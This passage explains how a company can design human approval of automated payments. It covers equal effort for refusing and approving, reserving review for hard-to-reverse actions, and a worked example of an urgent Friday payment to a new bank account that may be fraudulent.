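Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants labelling data corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. If the clerk can approve an invoice with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the company is encouraging her to approve. It should require a reason for both decisions or for neither.

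The company can also reserve human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as a first payment to a new bank account. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, describes an engineer who similarly lets the automated check approve actions in his own coding but reviews each action himself when the work affects other teams.

Selective approval clearly saves time, but it may not improve each decision. In Yan's experiment, both groups that received fewer approval requests blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions than the group that decided on every action. The company should therefore spend some of the time it saves on checking the remaining payments more thoroughly, for example by calling the supplier.

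### An urgent payment on a Friday

At half past four on a Friday, the payment system holds an invoice for €1,840 because the bank account is new. Someone writes from the supplier's email address that the 40 chairs won't arrive on Monday unless the company pays today. Nobody answers the supplier's phone. The sales director needs the chairs for an event and tells the clerk to release the money.

The clerk can recognize the danger and knows what she would need to check, but she doesn't have time to check it or, in practice, the authority to refuse. If she approves the payment and the email came from a thief, the audit trail will show her name, which would make her a liability sponge in Htin's sense.

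Refusing could also be a mistake. If going without the chairs would cost the company €500, and paying a false demand would cost €1,840, paying is the better choice when the chance of fraud is below about 21%. In the earlier example, only one change of account in 100 was fraudulent, but the chance is higher here because thieves like to create urgency. Nobody in the office can say how much higher, and the director is badly placed to guess because of wanting the event to go ahead.

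The company could let the director accept the risk in his own name, up to an amount it can afford to lose, and keep the clerk's objection on record. The director would then have to explain any loss from a payment he insisted on. Nobody should be able to skip the phone call for a payment large enough to threaten the company, even if the call delays delivery of the chairs.
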